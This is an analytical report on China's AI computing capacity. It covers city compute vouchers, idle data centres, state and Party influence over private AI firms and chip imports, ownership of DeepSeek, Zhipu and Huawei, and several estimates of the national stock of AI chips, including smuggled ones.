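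The comparison with a bank is imperfect because chip-hours can't be stored. If the factory's chips sit idle overnight, those hours are lost. A deposit is a claim on chips that someone else will have free later, so a computing bank could run short if all its depositors were busiest in the same week.

These services also let the state learn what capacity exists. Under Shanghai's 2026 call for partners, suppliers that join the city's platforms must connect their chips, report the type and amount, and normally commit to at least a year.

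### Idle centres in the middle of a shortage

By late 2024 China seemed to have built too many data centres. Helen Fang, head of industrial research at HSBC, told Pan that some government-backed companies had built centres that sat idle. The idle centres tended to be far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand.

Pan cites a State Information Centre report that put usage on privately held servers below 5% at that time. The figure is for CPUs, the ordinary processors in every server, so it doesn't show that 95% of AI chips were idle. Companies often run CPUs far below full load so that they can handle the busiest hour. Other utilisation figures for Chinese computing measure different things.

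| Figure | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | Capacity in use at data centres in western China | 2021 |
| Below 5% | CPU use on privately held servers | 2024 |
| 71.4% | Racks in use, whatever they contain | Mid-2026 |
| Below 50%, then "full load" | Use of the national supercomputing internet before and after shared queues | 2026 |
| 94% | China Telecom's AI compute, with no definition | 2026 |

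None of these rates covers AI chips nationwide, and treating them as a series would suggest a trend that nobody has measured. The method in Shanghai's voucher form is better than most because it divides the chip-time jobs took up by the chip-time the customer rented. But a badly written program that holds 72 chips for a month still counts as full use.

Other evidence suggests demand has caught up with much of the supply. China's AI models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures in the CAICT report. Suppliers would also struggle to raise prices by a third if most of their chips were idle. But in 2026 the credit-rating agency Dagong still described long-term idle capacity alongside temporary shortages.

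Both can be true because AI chips are not interchangeable. If the start-up with the 2.76 million yuan bill could rent idle Chinese chips for 40% less, it would save 1.1 million yuan. But if its code runs only on Nvidia's software, it might need six engineers for three months to rewrite and test it. At 60,000 yuan a month each, they would cost 1.08 million yuan, nearly all of the saving. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that Chinese GPUs worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to train or run foreign ones needed Nvidia cards. CAICT also lists the cost of moving models between chips as one of the industry's main problems.

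Cluster size and long bookings add to the mismatch. A laboratory that needs 10,000 linked chips can't use a few hundred in each of several provinces, and a company that has booked a cluster for a year may leave part of it unused while others queue for the same chips. Vouchers lower the price of renting available chips, but they don't help users who need a different kind.

The growth of inference may help some of the small centres, since inference is easier to spread across sites than training. CAICT expects inference to rise from less than 30% of demand to more than 70%. It doesn't say when, but one of CAICT's footnotes cites a forecast from the market researcher IDC that put inference at 72.6% as early as 2025. If IDC was right, much of the shift has already happened, and the centres that are still idle probably have problems with their chips, software or location that more demand won't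 fix.

### What a voucher lets the state decide

Vouchers give governments some influence over which projects go ahead. Beijing pays up to half the computing bill for research institutes working on robots, scientific AI, agents and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. It pays a tenth for an ordinary new model. This gives an undecided research group a good reason to choose a favoured field. Shanghai's list of priority fields includes advertising and tourism as well as self-driving cars, so it is too broad to influence anyone's choice much.

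Some rules limit the type of work that qualifies. Shenzhen pays for training and for inference that tests a model during training, but not for running a finished chatbot for the public. 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) lets E-Town's separate model vouchers pay only for services that have filed with the national internet regulator. Officials also have some discretion. At one Shanghai incubator for AI start-ups, the operating company recommends a rate for each tenant.

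The state also gets information that few companies would publish. A Shanghai official with the full set of voucher claims could see how large a start-up's models are, how much data it trains them on and which chips it uses.

These terms do not give the city control over the chips. The customer chooses what to run, and the city's main sanctions are to refuse the claim or take the money back. A company that dislikes the terms can pay full price, which is easy for a large company but may be impossible for a start-up with a 60% discount and a few months of cash. The highest subsidy cap in Beijing's city-wide scheme, 30 million yuan, is less than 0.04% of Tencent's capital spending in 2025.

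All five schemes also require the customer and supplier to be unrelated, so hyperscalers can't claim for training models in their own clouds. ByteDance's model developers, for example, can't claim for chips they get from Volcano Engine.

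## Party and government influence over private AI firms

ByteDance and Alibaba have little use for vouchers, but they can't import Nvidia chips without Beijing's permission, and in 2026 they got far fewer chips than they wanted. This is influence, a form of state direction in which a private company holds the compute but the state can change what the company buys, builds or runs.

Officials can use much of this influence at any time, for example by refusing a licence or advising an executive against a purchase. The state also has emergency powers, such as taking over servers in a war, which need a formal decision first. It makes sense to count the two separately because emergency powers cover every chip in the country. Including them would put the state's share at 100%, and the same method would give a similar figure for many other countries.

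### Party organisations

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with three or more full Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters, while in a private company the Party organisation promotes Party policy and supervises the company's compliance with the law. ByteDance's Party secretary therefore has no formal right to approve or block an order for 10,000 chips.

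According to the Party's own statistics, 73% of private companies had a Party organisation at the end of 2017, but that figure is a poor measure of the organisations' power. In April 2018, regulators shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app run by ByteDance. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to strengthen Party work and said he would increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance already had a Party committee, but it evidently hadn't prevented the shutdown, and the company changed its behaviour because of pressure from the regulators.

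Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, studied how listed Chinese companies changed their charters between 2015 and 2018, when the Party wanted a formal role in state-owned firms. Most state-owned firms wrote the Party into their charters. Only about 6% of private firms, which were not required to, did the same. This is evidence against treating a Party organisation in a private firm as equivalent to one in a state carrier. But charters don't record informal contact, and a Party secretary who is also a senior executive may have influence that never appears in a company document.

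### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state stake, often about 1%, with special rights such as a board seat or a veto. The rights usually come from each company's articles of association, so they vary.

In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary that held licences for ByteDance's Chinese news and video apps. One of the three bodies was a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats. In January 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator's fund had also taken 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba subsidiary in digital media.

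Golden shares probably give the state less influence over compute than their fame suggests. The Alibaba and ByteDance subsidiaries in which it holds them both deal with media, which suggests that the regulator mainly wanted a say over content. Alibaba's cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine operate through other companies. A state director at the news subsidiary might learn about the group's plans and could probably put pressure on an editor, but has no obvious way to tell the cloud business which computing jobs to run.

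### Investment funds, licences and informal instructions

State funds also buy ordinary stakes, which give them the rights attached to those shares. Central and local governments both want equity in start-ups, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist, because a state shareholder can put off foreign customers and regulators. So at least some founders think they can refuse state money.

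Officials can veto AI products through licensing. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a service offered to the public that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public in August 2023, after receiving approval. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model on 10,000 chips without registering it, though it risks being unable to release an expensive product. Graylin and colleagues found that regulators mostly care about content and information security. Those concerns have little to do with how a company allocates its chips.

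Cloud companies need telecom licences. Revoking Alibaba's licence would stop it from renting out computing power, but it would also cut off thousands of customers, including government offices. Officials are unlikely to do this over a small disagreement.

Informal instruction is easier for officials. A regulator calls in a company's managers, or phones them, and tells them what it wants them to do. Officials often publish no order, so the company has nothing to appeal against and outsiders learn about the instruction only from leaks. This channel has the best-documented effect on private AI compute.

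### Duties to assist

The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. It also lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must later return and pay for. The list doesn't include computing power. A demand for a customer's data stored in a private cloud fits the law much better than a takeover of the cloud's chips.

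The National Defence Mobilisation Law is a better legal basis for a takeover than the intelligence law, since it covers civilian equipment and facilities of all kinds. However, the standing committee of China's legislature must first decide on a mobilisation, and owners are entitled to get their property back or receive compensation. Officials are not publicly known to have used either law to take over an AI cluster. This is only weak evidence that they haven't used the intelligence law, because companies that help with intelligence work must keep it secret.

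### The orders on Nvidia chips

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials began to discourage companies from buying the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. That September, the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the *Financial Times*. Several companies that had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips told their suppliers to stop work.

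Reuters reported in November 2025 that data centres with state money faced a stricter rule, under which new projects with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. If a project was less than 30% complete, its owner had to remove any foreign chips already installed and cancel plans to buy more. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. It was unclear whether the rule applied in every province. It is also unclear whether "any state funding" includes the help that many private projects get from a city, such as cheaper loans.

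The rule gave Chinese chip designers guaranteed customers. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes a "protected runway" for Huawei and its Chinese rivals, consisting of procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked clouds and data centres to move away from Nvidia. The unpublished draft plan for a national network would have extended this protection with an 80% quota for Chinese technology.

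In January 2026 the United States eased its rules on Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than the H20, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then held back the imports. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report.

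The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to about 590 EFLOPS. That is 23% of China's official total for September 2026 and about two and a half times the combined figure reported by the three state carriers. By withholding a permit, the government affected the amount of compute in private hands more than it could have with any voucher scheme.

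Several large internet companies were exceptions, each obtaining about 10,000 H200s in the months before November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, or almost 10,000 for each of the ten approved companies.

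Ten thousand high-end chips is also about enough to train a large general model from scratch. Perhaps officials wanted each company to have enough Nvidia chips for its main training runs and to use Chinese chips for everything else. This isn't in any published policy, and the number may be what the companies managed to negotiate.

MIIT may make another exception. In September 2026, it asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many RTX PRO 5500s they planned to buy, and it told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases. The chip is a new Nvidia model for high-end desktop computers. AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) attributes the story to the technology news site The Information and notes that Reuters couldn't verify it. The Information's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* links the possible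 exception to a shortage of computing power for chatbots and agents.

In mid-November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-class chips to China and had no plans to ship more. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company's sales forecast excludes data-centre revenue from China. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Beijing's restrictions are the most likely reason, but the American arrangement was also awkward because it required individual licences and imposed a 25% tariff on chips that had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

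### How companies adapted

No large Chinese company is known to have openly defied the chip orders, but many found other ways to get computing power. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Chinese chips' share of the home market rose from 30% in 2024 to more than 50% by July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

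Beijing's orders only partly explain the shift to Chinese chips. Companies would have bought more of them anyway, because US export controls had already made Nvidia's best chips hard to get. The H200s that piled up in Hong Kong are better evidence of the Chinese government's influence, because Washington had approved sales of that chip and companies still wanted it.

Using Chinese chips takes extra time and engineering. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's newer GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as one of Huawei's recent Ascend chips. It calculates that a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days to train on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s.

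Those figures overstate the harm from Beijing's own orders, because US rules restrict Chinese access to the GB300 anyway. The H200 is the more relevant comparison. On paper, the Ascend chips in the Atlas 900 are only about a fifth slower than the H200, though Huawei's software and the time lost to failures would widen the gap in practice.

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train their leading models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB300), which they access through partners outside China. Beijing hasn't visibly stopped them, perhaps because it sees foreign data centres as a useful stopgap while Chinese chips catch up.

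### DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. It then raised about 156 billion yuan in two rounds within a few months. Some of that money came from the state, though the size of the state's stake is easy to exaggerate.

DeepSeek's first funding round, of about 51 billion yuan, closed in June and appeared in the company register on 14 July. It gave the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund, a direct stake of 0.28%, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). A holding platform for the other new investors got 8.52%. Some state banks also had tiny indirect interests through a green development fund. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round himself, which helped him keep control of the company, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

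The second round raised up to 105.5 billion yuan and appeared in the register in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) put the company's post-round value at about 615.5 billion yuan. The new investors entered through another platform, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists each investor's share of that platform, which can be used to estimate their indirect stakes in DeepSeek.

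| State-linked investor | Share of the second-round platform | Implied interest in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.3% |
| China Life (through a fund) | 4.78% | 0.8% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.5% |
| Funds linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 0.3% |

State investors supplied about 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round and 2% in the first, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The second round's new shares make up about 17.4% of DeepSeek, so state investors bought about 4.7% of the company in that round. Including the national fund's first stake, which the second round diluted to 0.23%, the total is about 5%.

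Most of that 5% carries no control. In the first round, every investor except the national fund had to invest through an entity held by Liang, give up voting rights and keep the shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. In the second round, a company 99% owned by Liang manages the platform and controls its stake. Liang's own interest is about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is just above the two-thirds majority that Chinese law requires for major decisions such as mergers or changes to the company's articles.

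The national fund is the exception because it kept its voting rights. It put another 1 billion yuan into the second round, probably directly again, since the platform's 17.3% is slightly less than the 17.4% of new shares. If so, the fund would hold about 0.4%. Nobody has reported that it has a board seat or a veto, and without one its stake isn't a golden share. It can probably see the company's accounts and raise objections at shareholder meetings, but Liang can outvote it.

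The negotiations also suggest that DeepSeek had more bargaining power than its investors. One state-owned investor refused to invest through the platform and stayed out of the round, 杨 reports, and investors who asked for better terms were generally told there was no room to negotiate. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as "partially state-owned" and argue that its valuation depends partly on the expectation of state support. DeepSeek was already partially state-owned in July, but the government's direct stake was then 0.28%.

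The state seems to have influenced DeepSeek's choice of chips more through informal pressure than through ownership. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, so the company went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference. This happened long before any state fund owned a share in the company.

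In a leaked 2026 talk with investors, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been "allocated" roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. If they were as fast as the chips in the Atlas 900, they would provide about 12.5 EFLOPS, or 0.5% of the official national total. It is unclear who allocated them. Huawei may have rationed scarce chips among its customers, or officials may have given DeepSeek priority. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that 16,000 Ascend chips could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its later-stage training, but that the company still appears to keep Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

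### Zhipu

Zhipu AI grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and has taken money from several local governments. In March 2025, state-owned companies in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments of more than 1 billion, 500 million and 300 million yuan, respectively. Two Shanghai state investors followed that summer with another 1 billion yuan. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

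Four cities hold stakes in Zhipu, and together they may have less control over it than a single state shareholder would. Hangzhou and Chengdu each want the company's offices, jobs and tax payments in their own city. Graylin and colleagues report that China judges its regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. These criteria give a mayor little reason to care which model Zhipu trains on a rented cluster, as long as the company keeps growing in the city.

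Zhipu has also moved towards Chinese chips. In January 2026 it released an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. State influence may have contributed to this choice, but the US government had also made it much harder for Zhipu to buy American chips by putting the company on its trade blacklist a year earlier. It is hard to tell how much the local shareholders had to do with the decision.

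Zhipu rents much of its AI compute, which further complicates a count of the state's share. A cluster that Zhipu rents from China Telecom already counts as state-owned, so adding it again as compute "influenced through Zhipu" would count the same chips twice.

### Huawei

Formally, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about 1% of the company and a trade union committee owns the rest. Employees hold "virtual shares" that entitle them to part of the profits, and they have to give up the shares when they leave. They also elect representatives, who choose the board. Ren has a veto over some major decisions.

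In *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019), Balding and Clarke argued that Huawei's employees own a contractual claim on profits while the union committee owns the company, so Huawei is not employee-owned in the usual sense. Chinese trade unions answer to higher-level unions under the Communist Party. Balding and Clarke reasoned that if Huawei's union committee works like an ordinary Chinese union, the company could be considered effectively state-owned. Huawei replied that the union is only a legal vehicle for the employees' shares and does not run the business.

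Establishing who legally owns Huawei probably wouldn't settle who controls its compute. Nobody has shown that higher-level union officials choose Huawei's managers or tell them which chips to make. Huawei's commercial interests also match the government's. Orders to avoid Nvidia send customers to Huawei, so the government rarely needs to pressure the company.

Huawei also has less to lose abroad than the internet companies. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying Washington to take them off US restriction lists, while Huawei has accepted its own listing as permanent, according to Graylin and colleagues. Alibaba would lose some of its foreign business if it appeared to be under state control, but Huawei has already lost most of the business it would be risking.

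Influence over Huawei could affect much more than the chips in its own cloud. Huawei also supplies state-funded data centres that can no longer buy foreign chips, and private companies that can't get enough H200s. If officials could tell Huawei whom to supply first, they could decide which private AI companies grow, even without owning shares in them.

### Could a large company refuse?

Some observers think that no large Chinese company can refuse the Party, so all of its compute is in effect the state's. Their best evidence is the government's campaign against internet companies from 2020. Officials stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due, and a few months later fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, which it accepted. A company that has been through this would know that refusing the government is risky, even without a written order.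 *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) similarly argues that large private companies in China depend on the state's favour much as state-owned ones do, so legal ownership is a poor guide to state control.

Others think control is selective and expensive. On this view, companies compete, pursue profit and bargain with officials. Officials need the companies for growth and technology and can't supervise everything they do. Yu calls the system "managed pluralism" and quotes the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The campaign against internet companies fits this view because it hurt investment and the government later softened its approach.

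The two views lead to different predictions about how companies respond to the government's chip orders. If companies can't refuse, they would obey quickly even when doing so badly hurts their business, and any exceptions would serve the state's plans. If they bargain, they would keep asking for Nvidia chips after officials have said no, look for substitutes, and win exceptions when the shortage gets bad enough.

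Companies obeyed quickly, dropping the RTX Pro 6000D within days, although some had wanted tens of thousands. The H200s held in Hong Kong are weaker evidence of obedience, because a company can't import chips that customs blocks, whether or not it wants to comply. They mainly show the government's power over imports.

Later events look more like bargaining. Companies still wanted the H200 after Beijing had restricted it, and several obtained about 10,000 each. MIIT then asked for their plans to buy another Nvidia chip while they were short of computing power. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after its trouble with Ascend and still raised money from a central government fund the next year. There is no visible sign that officials punished it for switching back.

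State shareholdings don't help much in deciding between the two views. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues traced the owners of all registered Chinese companies in *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (2020). They found that the largest private owners typically had direct investment from state-owned firms, and that the share of capital held by owners with such links had risen by almost 20 percentage points since 2000. State investors are so common among big companies that their presence is weak evidence of who makes the decisions.

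The evidence suggests that the state controls what AI companies may buy, but that the companies decide most of what they do with their chips. Officials blocked large purchases, and the companies complied. But there is no documented case of officials ordering Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance to give a running cluster to a government job against its will. Such an order would be the best test of whether the state effectively controls private compute, though it might well stay secret. In July 2026, lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models. At the same time, news reports described officials meeting with technology companies about restricting foreign access to the best models. Lab leaders may not know what officials have asked of other companies.

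If compute counts as state-influenced whenever officials could block its owner's next purchase of foreign chips, almost all private capacity in China qualifies, but almost none does if officials must be known to have chosen the computing jobs it runs. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are harder to classify under either test. Chinese customs can't hold them at the border, and a requisition order from Beijing has no legal force in a Malaysian data centre. Officials could still press the company to cancel the lease or change the job, since its managers and most of its customers are in China.

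## Estimating China's total AI compute from outside

An analyst needs a total for all Chinese AI compute to express any of these tests as a percentage. Published totals for late 2025 and early 2026 range from about 1.6 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. They come from official statistics or from counts of chips sold and smuggled, and satellite estimates of individual data centres offer a partial check. The totals differ most in what they cover, and the highest include chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

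### The official count

*我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports MIIT's total for China's AI compute at the end of June 2026 as 2,185 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. That is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s at 0.989 PFLOPS each.

MIIT announces the total without explaining how it calculates it. The most likely source is the data that owners enter in its register, which covers sites with more than 100 standard racks. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* describes an older method, which excluded Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. If MIIT also excludes them, the official total omits the Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong warehouses.

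Self-reporting can make the total too high or too low. A landlord and a tenant might both report the same cluster, and a city that has promised a certain number of EFLOPS has a reason to round up. An owner of smuggled chips may prefer to leave them out.

Precision could matter more than any of these. Manufacturers advertise 8-bit speeds that are twice the 16-bit ones. Many also quote a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation and doubles the figure again. An owner who copies the wrong line from a data sheet reports twice the real capacity. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS at 32 bits, and some older centres may still report at that precision, which would understate their 16-bit capacity.

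| If the 2,185 EFLOPS were | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All 16-bit | 2.2 million |
| One quarter 8-bit, the rest 16-bit | 1.9 million |
| Half 8-bit, half 16-bit | 1.7 million |
| All 8-bit | 1.1 million |
| 1% 32-bit, the rest 16-bit | 2.5 million |

The last row shows how sensitive the total is to compute reported at 32-bit precision. Even 22 EFLOPS reported that way would represent more than 300,000 chips.

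Provincial figures are a weak check on the national total. Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, had 65.51 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That is 4% of the national total and not much above the average of 51 EFLOPS for the 31 mainland provinces and regions. This seems low for a province that came second in a national computing index, but it doesn't clearly contradict the national total, because the index covers more than AI chips and Qingyang alone had more than 100 EFLOPS by then.

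A forecast by the market researcher IDC gives more cause for doubt. In November 2025, Tao quoted it as 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of that year, but the official figure was 1,590 EFLOPS, about 53% higher.

### "6,000 times higher"

The widely repeated suggestion that China has a vast hidden stock of compute began in April 2026 with a *South China Morning Post* article, which The Star reprinted as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The article compares MIIT's figure for March 2026, 1,882 EFLOPS, with China's computing power on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ratio of 6,000 implies that the Chinese machines on the list total about 0.3 EFLOPS.

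The Top500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a 64-bit mathematical test, while MIIT adds up theoretical 16-bit speeds. Comparing these figures directly would make a cluster of 10,000 H100s, with a theoretical 9.9 EFLOPS, more than five times as powerful as El Capitan, the American supercomputer that led the list with 1.8 EFLOPS. The article does adjust for precision, which cuts the Chinese total to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS, still about 400 to 700 times the Top500 figure.

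The rest of the gap comes from which machines are on the list. Owners submit their own results, and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their most advanced systems. A company that runs a chatbot on thousands of accelerators also has little reason to submit results. The Top500 is therefore not an estimate of China's AI compute, and the article warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. Analysts who tried to count China's AI chips that spring got totals close to MIIT's.

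### Counting the chips

The fullest public count is in Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in spring 2026. He counted the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled in or made, as well as those that Chinese firms could use remotely.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
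| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most reliable part of the estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies and disclose much about their sales to China in their filings. Nearly half of the legally imported compute comes from about 1.5 million H20s, each with 15% of an H100's peak speed. The H20 has unusually fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it may be better than an H100 at inference. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore undervalues H20s for inference, which is probably what most of them are used for.

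Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese chips. Alibaba's T-Head was second with 70,500. These figures rely on the designers' published speeds, and poor software could make the chips much slower in practice.

The count doesn't subtract chips that have failed. This probably doesn't change the total much, because the chips are fairly new. If every A100 and A800 that China bought legally had already failed, Zakaria's figure for chips inside China would fall by only 6%. Failures among smuggled chips are harder to judge, since Nvidia doesn't service them.

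Excluding chips abroad, Zakaria counts 1.8 million H100-equivalents. MIIT's totals convert to 1.6 million for the end of 2025 and 1.9 million for March 2026. Zakaria used 8-bit speeds and MIIT uses 16-bit ones, but this hardly changes the conversion because most of these chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast at 8 bits. The agreement makes a large precision error in the official total unlikely. It doesn't settle whether MIIT counts smuggled chips, because excluding them lowers Zakaria's figure to 1.4 million, which is about as close to the official year-end total as 1.8 million is.

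### How much came in by smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a higher estimate of smuggling. It puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch's researchers estimated the same flow from both ends. On the export side, they added up the cases in American indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of that comes from two cases. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. The researchers then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. They assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is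 detected, most likely about a quarter. This gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate from the Chinese side is 700,000 chips, which is the number of grey-market dealers times the number of chips each one sells, plus an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because they include some of the same cases and their ranges are very wide. The detection rate is mostly a guess, based partly on how often the authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

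Epoch's estimate is higher than Zakaria's mainly because its researchers think more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. They also estimate that the known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025.

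*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China. At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip of an H100 server, 1.5 gigawatts is 1.2 million chips, and newer models would provide more computing power from the same electricity. The estimate includes chips that arrived in 2026, so it could be higher than Epoch's without contradicting it.

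Part of the public evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, so average prices are more useful evidence. Servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

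### Can chip supply explain the official growth?

MIIT's total jumped by about 540 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 550,000 H100s. By Zakaria's count, Huawei's entire output of its two main AI chips since early 2024 came to about 700,000 H100-equivalents. China is unlikely to have installed nearly that much new compute in one quarter, so MIIT more likely added centres that were already running but had not yet been counted.

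The growth in 2026 is easier to explain, but only on generous assumptions. The official total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS, or 1 million H100-equivalents, between January and September. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in all of 2026, according to Feith's article for the Hudson Institute. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, Huawei's output would be 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The H200s that Beijing let in add roughly 100,000 more.

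Other Chinese designers and smuggling would have to supply the rest. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026. If this was all eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, and they all reached China, they would add another 550,000 H100-equivalents. The total would then roughly match the official growth if Huawei is at the top of its range. If Huawei is at the bottom, a large part of that growth has no obvious source, although some chips sold in late 2025 would have come into use in 2026.

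The same think tank puts American output for 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, at least 43 times Huawei's. This comparison of production overstates the gap in what developers can use, because American companies sell chips worldwide and Chinese firms rent some of them.

### Working backwards from demand

ChinaTalk also published Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which bases its estimate on the work the chips do. Corvino calculated that China's chatbots, business software, video tools, recommendation systems and surveillance need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. He assumed that installed inference chips are in use 55% of the time, which raises the number to 431,000, and added 128,000 for training. He then divided the total by 20%, his guess at the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are working at a given moment. This gave 2.8 million,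 the same as Zakaria's estimate.

The match is weak evidence that either is right. Corvino's answer would be 5.6 million if 10% of the chips are working and 1.9 million if 30% are. He also seems to correct for idle time twice. His 559,000 installed chips already include idle ones, and only about 270,000 of them would be busy at an average moment. Dividing 270,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million. His estimate is more useful for showing which jobs need the most compute. For instance, 300 million casual chatbot users together need only about 1,000 H100s.

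### A data centre from above

Satellite images can show whether a reported data centre exists and roughly how much power it can use. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's campus in Horinger, near Hohhot, is an example of how researchers use such images to estimate the number of chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains the method, and *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the history of each building.

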